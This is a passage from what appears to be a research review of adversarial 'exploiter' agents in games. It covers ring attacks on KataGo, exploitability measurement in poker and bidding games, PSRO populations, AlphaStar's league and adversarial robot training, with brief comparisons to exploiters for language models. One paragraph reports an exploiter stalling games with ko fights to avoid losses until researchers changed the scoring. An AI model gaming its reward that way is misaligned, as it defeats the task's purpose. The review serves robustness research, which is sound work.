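The atari and gift exploiters make a better comparison because both started from the same early checkpoint and used the same method. That checkpoint already favored ring attacks, since it won by surrounding large groups that were short of liberties. Tseng and colleagues note that the atari attack still resembles the checkpoint's play. The gift exploiter moved away from this style, so the starting point made a ring attack easier to find but did not guarantee it.

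The results may have differed because the targets did. The December 2023 network had trained on ring positions that people had collected by hand, while the ninth-round network had played 18% of its defensive games against a single line of exploiters. The ninth-round network faced another ring attack instead of the new kind, which counts against the idea that more training against rings simply pushes exploiters toward other weaknesses. Perhaps the hand-picked positions covered more kinds of ring, or perhaps the difference was luck, but we can't tell from one run against each target.

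The gift exploiter's training suggests one way luck could affect which weakness a search finds. Partway through, the exploiter learned to drag games out to the 900-move limit with ko fights, in which the players keep recapturing single stones. This happened in 59% of its games. The researchers changed the scoring so that an unfinished game was worse than any defeat, and the stalling stopped. Ko fights involve repetition, so the stalling may have brought the exploiter closer to a trap based on superko, though this is only a guess.

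In another run, Tseng and colleagues trained a copy of the 2022 KataGo network to beat the original. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point other exploiters had made clear progress. It might have improved later. Still, the exploiter that started with the most skill at Go made the least progress, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an exploiter's general ability determines what it finds.

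### Rare positions or the wrong architecture?

In his comments on *Beyond the Board*, Wu argues that rings are too rare in self-play for KataGo to learn them well, and that its knowledge of ordinary groups doesn't carry over. Fights involving rings vary in the size of the ring, whether it has an eye, whether the group inside is dead, alive or unsettled, and how many liberties each side has. This makes for a huge number of cases, and KataGo is likely to misjudge many of them. An exploiter happens to find one or two, and once it can win, it has little reason to look for the rest. Wu therefore doesn't read much into which kind of ring an exploiter ends up using.

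This explains why exploiters kept returning to rings, why the details differed, and why fixing one version of the weakness left others exploitable. It also helps explain why the exploiters got stuck in rounds five, six and eight, since an attack that wins some games can keep an exploiter from trying a different one. Exploiters for language models similarly narrow to a few kinds of attack.

Whether the exploiters found one weakness many times or many weaknesses depends on how weaknesses are counted. To a human, the rings are all alike, and the defender can usually capture the group inside in time. Tseng and colleagues conclude, however, that what KataGo learns from one variation does not transfer smoothly to the next. If all positions with rings count as one weakness, the later searches mostly repeated an old find. If each variation is a separate gap in KataGo's knowledge, the searches found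 something new in almost every round, but always closely related to the earlier finds. Either way, a designer who had seen only these attacks would have had no warning of the gift attack.

The transformer result is evidence against convolutions alone causing the problem, but the architecture may still matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a convolutional network with one that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. The networks played the original exploiter from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The exploiter's attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. That is a large improvement, but Ju and colleagues didn't train a new exploiter against the mixed network, and KataGo's other defenses had also looked effective until someone trained a new exploiter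 against them.

With convolutions ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play, because playing an identical opponent may discourage exploration. But Ju and colleagues trained both of their networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play, and the convolutional one still lost most of its games. That network was weaker than KataGo, so the comparison is rough. The rarity of rings would explain both cases, because they are scarce in human play too. Wu says a notable one comes up in top professional games only every few years.

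### Would enough attacks fix it?

Tseng and colleagues are somewhat hopeful because KataGo needed little compute to learn to resist any fixed attack. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go engine fully robust. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them, so they call for faster ways to produce varied exploiters. They also suggest training methods that maintain many different strategies, and defenses that keep updating while an attacker is still learning.

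One sign of progress is that the atari exploiter and its companion both failed at high visit counts, whereas the original exploiter had quickly extended its attack to stronger versions of the undefended KataGo. But training on two different collections of ring positions left some of the same weaknesses in place. The ninth-round exploiter won 36% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, though it had never played against that network before.

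A larger collection would also omit any weakness that the search behind it missed. Thousands of variations on the ring would not teach KataGo about superko. Wu doubts that examples can cover even all the ring positions, because liberties, eyes and interacting groups combine in too many ways. In an interview for the podcast *All Things Go*, which Go Magic published in edited form, he says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved and expects that KataGo will always misjudge some positions. Neural networks seem to need far more examples than humans, who usually get the idea after a few.

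KataGo has changed a good deal since these attacks. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked was from May 2024. They chose it partly because adapting their software to a larger design released that month would have taken extra work. KataGo's training site now lists newer networks, including a much larger one from April 2026 that became its highest-rated. Later in 2026, KataGo released networks based on transformers. The Go analysis service AI Sensei reports in its announcement, *Transformers are here*, that these misread complicated fights less often.

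Neither page reports results against cyclic attacks. Higher ratings don't show that the networks resist these attacks, because the ratings come from games between KataGo networks. Wu's interview is still the best source on how recent versions fare, and in it Wu describes fewer errors but no cure. The new transformers allow a test that Tseng and colleagues could not run, because their own transformer engine never trained on KataGo's special positions. No newly trained exploiter has yet faced a network that combines a transformer architecture with that training.

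## How close do learned exploiters come to the true worst case?

Nobody can say how much the Go exploiters missed, because nobody can compute a best response to KataGo. In some smaller games, researchers can compute one and compare it with what an exploiter achieves. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which studies agents that learn to exploit weak poker players, reports an agent's average winnings as a fraction of a best response's. A fraction of 1 means that no exploiter could have won more on average. Most of the evidence comes from poker, where the fraction ranges from almost 1 to below zero, depending on the target and on how the researchers set up the exploiter.

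### Exact answers in limit hold'em

In Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards, up to five shared cards appear on the table, and there are four rounds of betting. The two-player limit version fixes the bet sizes but still has about 9 × 10^17 game states. Checking them all at three billion a second would take ten years, so designers judged their poker programs, or bots, mostly by tournaments.

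*Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) describes a faster way to calculate an exploiter's best response to a target. The program steps through the sequences of bets and shared cards that an onlooker could see, and at each point it considers all the possible private hands, up to 1,326, together. It tracks how likely the target is to hold each hand, given how the target would have bet with it, and picks the best action for each hand the exploiter could hold. This gives the same answer as the full calculation with far fewer lookups of the target's strategy.

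The researchers measured the exploitability of more than three dozen strategies, using ten years of processor time in total. Strategies based on more detailed models of the game were generally less exploitable, but less exploitable strategies did not always do better in tournaments. The bot Polaris beat professional players in 2008 but was still exploitable. According to course slides from Swarthmore College, an ideal opponent would have won an average of roughly a quarter of a big bet per game against it, a big bet being the larger of the two fixed bet sizes.

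### Looking one action ahead

No-limit hold'em lets players bet any number of their chips, which makes the exact calculation infeasible. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested bots with local best response, an exploiter that does no learning. It has access to the target's strategy, so it can use Bayes' rule after each of the target's actions to compute the exact probability of every hand the target might hold. It then values each possible action as if neither player will bet again.

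Let P be the chips in the pot, c the chips needed to call, and w the chance of winning if both players only check or call from here on. For a raise of b chips, let f be the chance that the target folds, and w′ the chance of winning against the hands that the target would not fold. Folding is worth zero, and the other actions are worth:

call: w · P − (1 − w) · c

raise: f · P + (1 − f) · [w′ · (P + b) − (1 − w′) · (c + b)]

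Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, calling costs nothing and w is 0.6, so checking is worth 60. If a bet of 100 makes the target fold 40% of the time and w′ is 0.5, the bet is worth 40 + 0.6 × (100 − 50) = 70, so the exploiter bets.

Local best response is greedy, and its results depend heavily on when the researchers let it bet. Against a target that always calls, with 200 big blinds on each side (the big blind is the larger of the forced opening bets), the best response waits for all the cards and then bets everything if it is more likely than not to be ahead. This wins about 50 big blinds a hand. When Lisý and Bowling let local best response bet from the first round, it won only 34, because it bet everything as soon as its chances passed 50%. When they made it check or call for the first two rounds, it won 49.

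Waiting made an even bigger difference against real bots. Lisý and Bowling tested four entrants from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the bots that came second and third in 2016. With 56 betting options from the first round onward, local best response won 0.57 big blinds a hand from Hyperborean 2014, a bot from the University of Alberta. With the same options in only the last two rounds, it won 4.68. A bot that folds every hand loses 0.75, so a researcher who ran only the first version might have thought Hyperborean was safer than folding. All four bots lost more than 3 big blinds a hand to the exploiter's better settings. The top three bots of 2016 had been within 0.024 big blinds a hand of each other in their matches, which did not indicate losses this large.

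Giving a greedy exploiter more options can reduce its winnings, which can't happen with a true best response. Against Slumbot, the runner-up in 2016, local best response won 4.02 big blinds a hand when it could bet only the size of the pot or all its chips, but 3.76 when it could choose among 56 bets. None of these changes affected the target or made the exploiter a better poker player in general. They support the view that exploiter searches reveal only what the search can find, since a rule about when to start betting changed measured exploitability eightfold.

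### Safe only in a simplified game

The bots were this exploitable because their designers had computed a nearly perfect strategy for a simplified version of no-limit hold'em rather than for the full game. The simplified version, called an abstraction, groups similar hands together and allows only a few bet sizes. During a real hand, the bot finds the closest situation in the abstraction and plays the strategy from there.

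An exploiter can attack the way a poker bot groups hands or the limited bet sizes it considers. When Lisý and Bowling restricted local best response to the bets in the Hyperborean bots' own simplified games, it still won more than 4.7 big blinds a hand. Because the bots faced no unfamiliar bets, these losses came mainly from treating different hands as if they were the same.

Another bot distinguished every hand, but its strategy covered only folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. Under those restrictions, Lisý and Bowling could compute an exact best response, which won just 0.09 big blinds a hand, so the bot looked nearly unexploitable. When local best response could use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2.40. It won 1.85 with just a handful of bet sizes that the bot's strategy didn't cover. Randomizing how the bot matched such bets to ones in its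 strategy only reduced the loss from 2.40 to about 1.98.

Local best response lost 0.54 big blinds a hand to this bot when limited to the bot's own bets, even though a best response would have won. It was too weak an exploiter to find the bot's small weakness inside this simplified game. The exact calculation could not find the large weakness outside the simplified game because it left out moves that a real opponent can make.

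Earlier experiments on toy poker games had shown that a more detailed simplification can make the resulting strategy more exploitable in the full game. In limit hold'em, however, Johanson and colleagues found that greater detail usually helped.

Some recent work avoids the problem by measuring exploitability in the original game. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) solves a version of the game simplified by a neural network, then tests the resulting strategy in the original. *NashDreamer* (2026) trains agents with a learned model of a game but computes their exploitability in the original. Measuring exploitability this way is only possible when the original game is small enough.

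### Learning a best response

Local best response uses a poker-specific rule of thumb to value positions. Timbers and colleagues replaced the rule with a neural network and a deeper search so that the method would also work in other games. They call this exploiter ISMCTS-BR.

Before each move, the exploiter uses the target's strategy to calculate the probability of every hidden state, such as the target's cards, and samples one. It then simulates play from that state, drawing the target's moves from the target's strategy, much as the Go exploiters did. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates how the game will end. After many simulations, the exploiter chooses its move according to how often it explored each move. The network learns to predict both the final results and the search's move choices, which improves later searches.

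Timbers and colleagues checked the method on simple targets whose exploitability they could compute. The table gives results for limit hold'em, in big blinds per hand, summed over the two positions.

| Target | Learned exploiter | Local best response | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.27 | 2.31 | 2.33 |
| Plays at random | 7.96 | 5.69 | 8.80 |

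Local best response did slightly better than the learned exploiter against the target that always calls, because its assumption about future play was exactly right. Against random play, where that assumption was wrong, it missed about a third of the exploitability, while the learned exploiter missed a tenth. In no-limit hold'em, a target that called half the time and raised the other half lost 47.9 big blinds a hand to the learned exploiter, about twice the 24.4 that Lisý and Bowling had reported for local best response.

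The learned exploiter's results also changed between versions of the study. In an earlier version, it found only 69% of the exploitability of an always-calling target in simplified no-limit hold'em, compared with 99% in the version Timbers and colleagues published in 2022. A target that always calls can't have become easier to beat, so the researchers must have changed the exploiter or how they measured its results.

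These targets are easy to exploit because they ignore their cards and make the same mistakes in every hand, so an exploiter starts winning early and has plenty to learn from. The method also beat some strong agents that search ahead, including ones based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go through self-play. But in chess it made no progress against the later versions of its target, and neither chess nor Go has an exact worst-case figure to compare the results with. Even for a Go player that moves at random, Timbers and colleagues had to assume that a best response would win every game. Their exploiter matched that, but success against random play is little evidence of how much the same method misses against AlphaZero.

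### Small flaws and rare ones

*How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (Naboulsi, 2026) gives a more systematic comparison, using a model of two bidders competing to take over a company. Naboulsi mixed different amounts of random play into a nearly perfect bidding strategy, producing targets with known exploitability from almost zero to 0.9. Naboulsi then trained exploiters against each target in five separate runs.

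| Exact exploitability | Exploiter's estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.900 | 0.903 |
| 0.043 | 0.039 |
| 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 0.004 | 0.001 |

The top estimate slightly exceeds the exact value because Naboulsi measured the exploiter's winnings over a sample of games. The exploiters found nearly all of the exploitability when it was larger, but only about half when it was 0.020. They missed more in a more complex version of the game, where each bidder received three separate clues to the company's value instead of one. In that version, the estimate was 0.028 when the exact exploitability was 0.050, and zero when it was 0.008.

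Naboulsi next used the method on a version with eight clues per bidder, which is too large for an exact calculation. The exploiters found no profitable way to deviate against the trained bidding agents, but they found one worth 0.071 against a naive bidder. Training the exploiters twice as long with a wider network did not raise their scores against the naive bidder or a random one. Naboulsi concludes that the trained agents' exploitability is below about 0.04, but acknowledges that this extrapolates from smaller games and is not a guarantee.

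The conclusion is reasonable if the trained agents' flaws resemble those in the test targets. Mixing random play into the targets spreads their mistakes evenly over the game, so an exploiter encounters them constantly. KataGo's weakness was mostly in positions that almost never arise unless an opponent steers toward them. An exploiter could measure the effect of evenly spread mistakes to within a few percent and still miss a flaw like KataGo's, however much an opponent could gain from it.

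### Larger games with exact answers

Better tests became possible in 2025, when Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released software that computes exact exploitability for five fairly large games. One is a version of Liar's Dice, and the other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart, compared with 936 in Leduc poker, which most earlier studies used. The software stores the games in a compact form and generates their payoffs as needed, so a calculation takes less than two minutes on ordinary hardware.

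Rudolph and colleagues argue that small games test the wrong skill. In Leduc, an agent repeatedly faces the same few situations and has to learn precise probabilities for them. In a large game, it has to play sensibly in a huge number of situations it has never seen. An exploiter that comes close to the exact answer in Leduc may therefore do much worse in a larger game.

Their results also show that performance depends heavily on tuning. Across 7,000 training runs, the reward for keeping play varied was one of the most influential settings for several common learning methods. The values that worked best on average were between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries use defaults between 0 and 0.01. These runs trained ordinary players, but exploiters often learn by the same methods, so a badly tuned exploiter could make a weak target look safe.

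Even these games may be too easy to explore. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks require little or no searching for rare rewards. It introduces longer games that do require it, and whose exploitability can be calculated exactly and quickly. These games would suit a test of the problem Timbers and colleagues met in chess, where the exploiter never won a game. Researchers have mainly used the games to compare trained players, but they could also train exploiters against those players and measure how much of the exact exploitability each exploiter finds.

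### When the exploiter's winnings fall

A falling exploiter score is hard to interpret without an exact figure for the worst case. *Beyond Reasoning* describes Solly, an agent that learned a small version of Liar's Poker through self-play. Players hold hidden digits and make rising claims about how often a digit appears across all hands. In the three-player game, an exploiter played against two fixed copies of Solly. It averaged about 1.0 units a round against a version from very early in training and about 0.25 against well-trained versions. Winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units a round.

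The decline is good evidence that Solly improved, because the exploiters followed the same training recipe each time. It is weaker evidence about how much exploitability remained. If the early version's true exploitability was 1.1, the later version's might be 0.3, and nearly all of the decline was real, or it might be 0.8, and the exploiter was missing most of the remaining exploitability. The scores would be the same in both cases. Naboulsi's exploiters found a smaller share of the exploitability as it shrank, so some of Solly's apparent progress could likewise come from flaws that had become harder to find.

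When the researchers made the exploiter's hidden layers four times as large, it did no better, so the original network probably wasn't too small. But the larger network used the same kind of learning and could have missed the same weaknesses. Each exploiter trained for a million steps, while Solly had learned from billions of hands.

Some language models also beat Solly in the two-player game once the researchers showed them what Solly's strategy would do in their position. This shows that an opponent could improve on Solly's play without training against it. It doesn't prove that the trained exploiter had missed anything, since the exploiter had also beaten Solly in that game, by about 12 units per 100 hands.

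For two players, an exact calculation on several versions of Solly might show how much of the decline was real, if it is feasible. With three digits each and three possible values, the game has 18 possible bids, fewer than the 20 in the version of Liar's Dice that Rudolph and colleagues' software handles in 11 seconds. But the calculation would be harder for Liar's Poker, because a player can also raise their own bid after a challenge, which adds many more sequences.

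## Does a larger population of exploiters find more?

Solly's exploiters all followed the same training recipe, so repeating the search would probably have missed the same weaknesses. A designer can instead train many exploiters, keep old versions of all of them, and have the target play against the whole collection. Populations like this have produced some of the strongest game-playing agents. They help most when the target keeps fixing one weakness by opening another. But they can't find a weakness that no member's search can reach, and in some experiments extra members soon stopped helping.

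### Why one opponent is not enough

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an exploiter blows wind at it from the north or the south. If a single exploiter always blows from the north, the robot learns to push back north, and it may fall over when the wind stops or turns. With several exploiters, another can learn to blow from the south, and the robot has to learn to walk carefully.

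Self-play can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. An agent that trains only against its latest version can move from C to B to A and back to C without getting any better. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, looked for this kind of forgetting in AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. Agents that trained only by self-play reached an Elo rating of 1,519, almost equal to the 1,540 reached by agents that also practised against past versions. But the self-play agents' win rate against their toughest past version averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the others.

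### How a population grows

A standard method for building a population is policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, survey its many variants, which share a loop:

1. Give each player a few strategies, and play games to estimate the average result of every pairing.
2. Solve this small game by finding a mixture of known strategies for each player such that neither could gain by switching to another known strategy.
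3. Hold the mixtures fixed, and train a new strategy for each player to do as well as possible against the other player's mixture.
4. Add the new strategies to the population and repeat.

The solution in step 2 is a Nash equilibrium of the small game, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium of the full game is perfect play, with an exploitability of zero. Step 3 is an exploiter search against a mixture of strategies.

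If step 3 always finds an exact best response, the loop reaches perfect play in any finite game. Step 2 ensures that no strategy in the population can gain against the current mixtures, so any best response that gains must be new. The loop can add only finitely many new strategies, so it eventually reaches a round where the best response gains nothing. At that point no strategy in the full game can gain, which means the current mixtures are perfect play.

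Adding exploiters until they find nothing new could take a very long time, because in the worst case the population has to include every strategy in the game. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of distinct strategies in tic-tac-toe alone at more than 10^567.

In large games, the exploiter in step 3 has to learn its response and may not find the best one. Bighashdel and colleagues explain that the loop still converges if the search always has some chance, however small, of finding a profitable strategy when one exists.

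### The fourth move

Suppose that someone adds a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors, and that it beats the other three and draws with itself. A PSRO search can return only rock, paper or scissors, perhaps because its designers left the fourth move out of their software. Starting from rock, the population grows like this:

| Round | Known moves | Solution of the small game | Search returns |
|---|---|---|---|
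| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | Each a third of the time | Nothing better |

In round 3, every move the search can return breaks even on average, so the apparent exploitability is 0. But the fourth move wins every game against the target, giving the target an average payoff of −1. The game is symmetric, so its value V is 0, and the true exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1, the highest possible in this game. An exact best-response calculation would have found the fourth move by round 3 at the latest, and the next solution would have been to play it every time, which is perfect play.

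More rounds would not help, because the search cannot find the fourth move. In general, a population can settle into an equilibrium among the strategies its search can reach, which need not be an equilibrium of the full game. Researchers call this a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium. Bighashdel and colleagues quote a modest interpretation of the term: "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE". Lisý and Bowling's poker bot, which looked safe only inside its own simplified game, is a real example.

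A population can also miss strategies it could reach. Early on, the small game contains few strategies, so a best response to its solution may be of little use in the full game. Bighashdel and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the small game. One remedy is to give every known strategy at least a small probability in the mixture, so new exploiters also train against opponents that have zero probability in the exact solution.

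### Why size should matter

Czarnecki and colleagues offer a theory of how large a population needs to be. They picture the strategies of a game as a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies at that level beat one another in cycles, as rock, paper and scissors do. The top is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play almost perfectly and few ways to lose to everyone. It is wide in the middle, where there are many styles of play, each with its own strengths and weaknesses.

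Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, so the middle of the skill range can be very large. In their proof, each player places stones on one half of the board to encode an identification number. Both players then look up which of them should win, and the other can resign. The rules allow this, although nobody plays Go this way.

One model of why size matters arranges strategies in layers. Every strategy beats all those in lower layers, and cycles occur only within a layer. Training repeatedly adds a strategy that beats every current member and drops an old one. If the population contains only part of a layer, the new strategy may come from the same layer, and training can go in circles. For example, a population containing only rock might move to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Once the population contains the whole layer, in this case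 rock, paper and scissors, any strategy that beats every member must come from a higher layer.

The researchers tested this on samples of about 1,000 agents for each of several games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. They started with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest available agent that beat the population on average. Small populations kept returning to earlier strategies. Above a critical size, which depended on the game, training reached the best strategies in almost every experiment. No population was large enough in an artificial game made up of cycles, while a single member was enough in one with a strict ranking.

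This is the best theoretical argument for large populations, but it is hard to apply. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that there is no simple way to find the width of the top without working through the whole game. Their experiments also picked each new member from a list of existing agents, so the search could always find a suitable one if the list contained it. The experiments show that a large population can stop training from going in circles, but not that it would discover a strategy missing from the list, such as the fourth move.

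Go also complicates the theory, which suggests that variety matters less as players improve, because the top narrows. The cyclic exploiter beat a superhuman engine but lost to a novice, so it doesn't fit neatly into any layer. Czarnecki and colleagues' looser version of the theory allows such cases. In that version, a group of strategies does at least as well overall as a lower group, though single members may lose to weaker ones. If that version is right, a designer can't ignore an exploiter just because it plays badly against everyone else.

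### Variety that doesn't make a population safer

Many versions of PSRO reward new members for being different from existing ones. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, show that common ways of measuring this difference can be misleading. They use two definitions:

- The policy hull of a population is the set of all strategies that a player can make by choosing among the members at random, with any fixed probabilities. If the members are "always rock" and "always paper", the hull includes playing rock a third of the time and paper the rest.
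- The population exploitability is the exploitability of the least exploitable strategy in the hull, averaged over the two players:

population exploitability = min over π in the hull of exploitability(π)

Enlarging the hull cannot raise population exploitability, because the old strategies are still available. Population exploitability reaches zero only when the hull contains perfect play. In the fourth-move game, the hull of rock, paper and scissors contains every mixture of the three, and all of them lose every game to the fourth move. Population exploitability is therefore 1, and adding more mixtures of those three moves doesn't change it.

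The measures that Yao and colleagues criticize instead use each member's scores against the known opponents. The gamescape is the range of scores that mixtures of members can achieve. Designers had assumed that a population with a larger gamescape was closer to perfect play, but Yao and colleagues prove that enlarging the gamescape is neither sufficient nor necessary for lowering population exploitability.

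Rock-paper-scissors can illustrate both halves of this result. Suppose the only known opponent always plays rock. One population has a single member, which plays each move a third of the time. This player is unexploitable and averages 0 against rock, so the population's gamescape is the single number 0. Another population contains "always rock" and "always paper", which score 0 and 1 against rock. Its gamescape is everything from 0 to 1, but even its least exploitable mixture, a third rock and two-thirds paper, loses an average of a third of a point per game to an opponent that always plays scissors. Switching from the first population to the second enlarges the gamescape and makes the player more exploitable, and switching back does the reverse.

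Measuring variety by results has two further problems. Strategies that work differently can score the same against the known opponents, so a new exploiter might find a new weakness and get no credit for it. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can also make its results look different by losing on purpose.

Their own method rewards a new member for behaving differently from every strategy in the hull, judged by what it does in each situation. In their experiments, this produced agents that were much less exploitable than those from earlier versions of PSRO. But a strategy can behave differently in ways that don't matter, and no bonus can lead a search to a move that the search cannot make. Designers who reward variety in exploiters for language models must also decide which differences count.

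### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar provides some of the best evidence that exploiters improve a target. Vinyals and colleagues trained a league with three kinds of agent. The main agents, which they wanted to make strong, played against themselves and past members of the league, with more games against the members that beat them most often. Main exploiters played only the current main agents and tried to find their weaknesses. League exploiters played all past members and looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. Both kinds of exploiter periodically started again from an agent trained to imitate human games.

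StarCraft II players choose one of three races, each with different units and abilities. The league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. It trained for 44 days and saved almost 900 versions of its agents. The final main agents placed above 99.8% of ranked human players.

Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller leagues on one map with one race to see what the exploiters contributed. Relative population performance compares two leagues, each using its best mixture of members.

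| League | Main agents' rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main exploiters added | 1,693 | 35% |
| League exploiters also added | 1,824 | 62% |

On the usual Elo scale, the total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 84% of games, so the exploiters clearly helped. But each step added a new kind of exploiter as well as more agents, and the experiment can't separate the effects of variety and numbers. Vinyals and colleagues treat relative population performance as a measure of exploitability, but the opponents were other trained agents, not true best responses. A weakness that all the leagues missed would not affect this measure.

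*Navigating the landscape of multiplayer games*, a later analysis, gives a rough idea of how varied the exploiters were. It grouped 888 agents from the final league into clusters by their results against one another. One cluster consisted mainly of specialized exploiters, while most league exploiters fell into clusters with the main agents. Because the clusters are based only on results, the specialized exploiters may still have targeted many different weaknesses.

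The starting point seems to have mattered even more than the exploiters. In another test on the simplified setup, an agent that learned without human games reached a rating of only 149, on a scale where a bot that does nothing scores 0 and the game's easiest built-in bot scored 418. An agent that learned from human games reached 1,540. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, and is very unlikely to discover by chance the thousands of steps needed to use them well. This test used only main agents, so it doesn't show how much a league of exploiters could have found without human games. But if exploiters explore in the same way, adding more of them would be a poor substitute for a good starting point.

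### Exploiters that could not keep up

As AlphaStar's training continued, its main exploiters did worse. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. The main agents also improved against a separate set of agents trained to follow particular human strategies, which is independent evidence of robustness. But the exploiters may have done worse partly because they had too little time to catch up after each restart.

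Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, built a smaller StarCraft II league at Tencent that generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. They first copied AlphaStar's design, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. Training each exploiter for as many steps between restarts as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days, so they used fewer steps. The exploiters could then hardly catch up with the main agent, which never restarted, and the gap grew over time. In several repetitions, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used only a few kinds of unit.

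Han and colleagues changed which agents the exploiters started from. Some started from agents trained on human games featuring a particular unit or strategy. Others continued from an earlier exploiter that won between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent, so they didn't have to relearn everything. These exploiters stayed competitive for the whole 57-day run. On the last day, the main agent won more than half its games against almost every earlier agent, but a few of the newest exploiters still beat it more than half the time.

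In a week-long comparison on the same hardware, the new design also produced stronger main agents than the copy of AlphaStar's design, and its exploiters used a wider range of units. The new design divided the exploiters' computing power among eight agents instead of four. Since the researchers also changed the starting points, we can't tell how much the extra agents mattered.

Han and colleagues interpret AlphaStar's results differently from its developers. They note that its main exploiters rarely caught up with the main agents late in training, and argue that the computing power would have been better spent elsewhere. Both interpretations can be true, since a target can become stronger while its exploiters also have too little time to catch up. But when exploiters that retain their progress can still beat a target, the failures of exploiters that repeatedly restart are weak evidence that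 it is robust.

A better search can also help without extra exploiters. In *Minimax Exploiter*, Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024) give an exploiter access to the target's own estimate of how well it is doing. Besides the usual reward for winning, the exploiter gets extra reward for moves that leave the target in positions the target estimates are bad. This provides feedback on every move instead of only at the end of the game. Exploiters trained this way learned much faster in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four.

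The method depends on how accurate the target's estimates are. The Connect Four target looked only three moves ahead, and an exploiter that relied entirely on the target's evaluation never learned to win, ending with an average score of about −0.75, where −1 means losing every game. The version that worked combined the real result with a small weight on the target's evaluation. KataGo's estimates would be a particularly poor guide to cyclic attacks, because an exploiter rewarded for lowering KataGo's confidence would get no reward until the trap was almost complete.

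### Testing population size directly

Vinitsky and colleagues varied the number of exploiters while keeping the total amount of training the same. Each exploiter learned to disturb the movements of a simulated robot (Hopper, Half-Cheetah or Ant). Robots trained with one exploiter did well against that exploiter but very badly against exploiters from other training runs. Robots trained with three generally did well against exploiters from any run, though the researchers averaged the results across each run's three exploiters, which could hide one especially damaging exploiter.

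The robots were also tested with altered friction, which they had not encountered in training. The table shows average reward by number of exploiters; higher rewards are better.

| Robot | None | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Only Half-Cheetah did better with five exploiters than with three. In a longer series with up to eleven exploiters, Hopper's performance peaked at three and then tended to decline. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect the decline occurred because each exploiter got less training as the population grew, though they didn't test this separately.

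The toy model of discovery shows how a larger population could find less, even when the target has plenty of weaknesses left. Suppose three exploiters each have a 20% chance of finding a weakness, so that at least one succeeds 49% of the time. Dividing the same training among twelve exploiters gives each a quarter as much. If an exploiter needs a long run before it makes any progress, its chance might drop to 2%, and the chance that any of the twelve succeeds would be only about 22%.

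Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, avoided this problem by giving every opponent as much training as the target. The opponents differed only in their random starting networks. The researchers then froze the target and trained new exploiters against it. In Laser Tag, where two players score by hitting each other with light beams, an exploiter needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat a target that had trained by self-play for 25 million. When the target had trained with 80 opponents, the exploiter needed almost twice as many. Results for targets trained with 20, 40 or 60 opponents generally fell in between, and the gains shrank as the population grew.

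Training a target and 80 opponents took 81 times as much computing power as self-play, but it didn't quite double the number of steps an exploiter needed. Czempin and Gleave argue that this protection can still be worthwhile if the defender has far more computing power than the attacker, or can limit how often an attacker may play the target.

Which defense looked better also depended on when exploiter training stopped. Exploiters trained for up to 50 million steps eventually beat the population-trained targets on average. Against the self-play targets, the exploiters' average performance got worse after about 20 million steps, apparently because their training became unstable. By the end, the self-play targets looked more robust, even though exploiters had beaten them sooner than the population-trained ones.

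In a second game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the goal and the other player has to work it out. Exploiters failed in the original game, so Czempin and Gleave added a channel through which players could send messages that had no effect on the rules or the score. A perfect player would ignore the messages, but when there were 50 or more possible messages, exploiters could confuse targets trained by self-play. Training against two opponents made the target much more robust, and populations of 4, 8 and 16 did no better.

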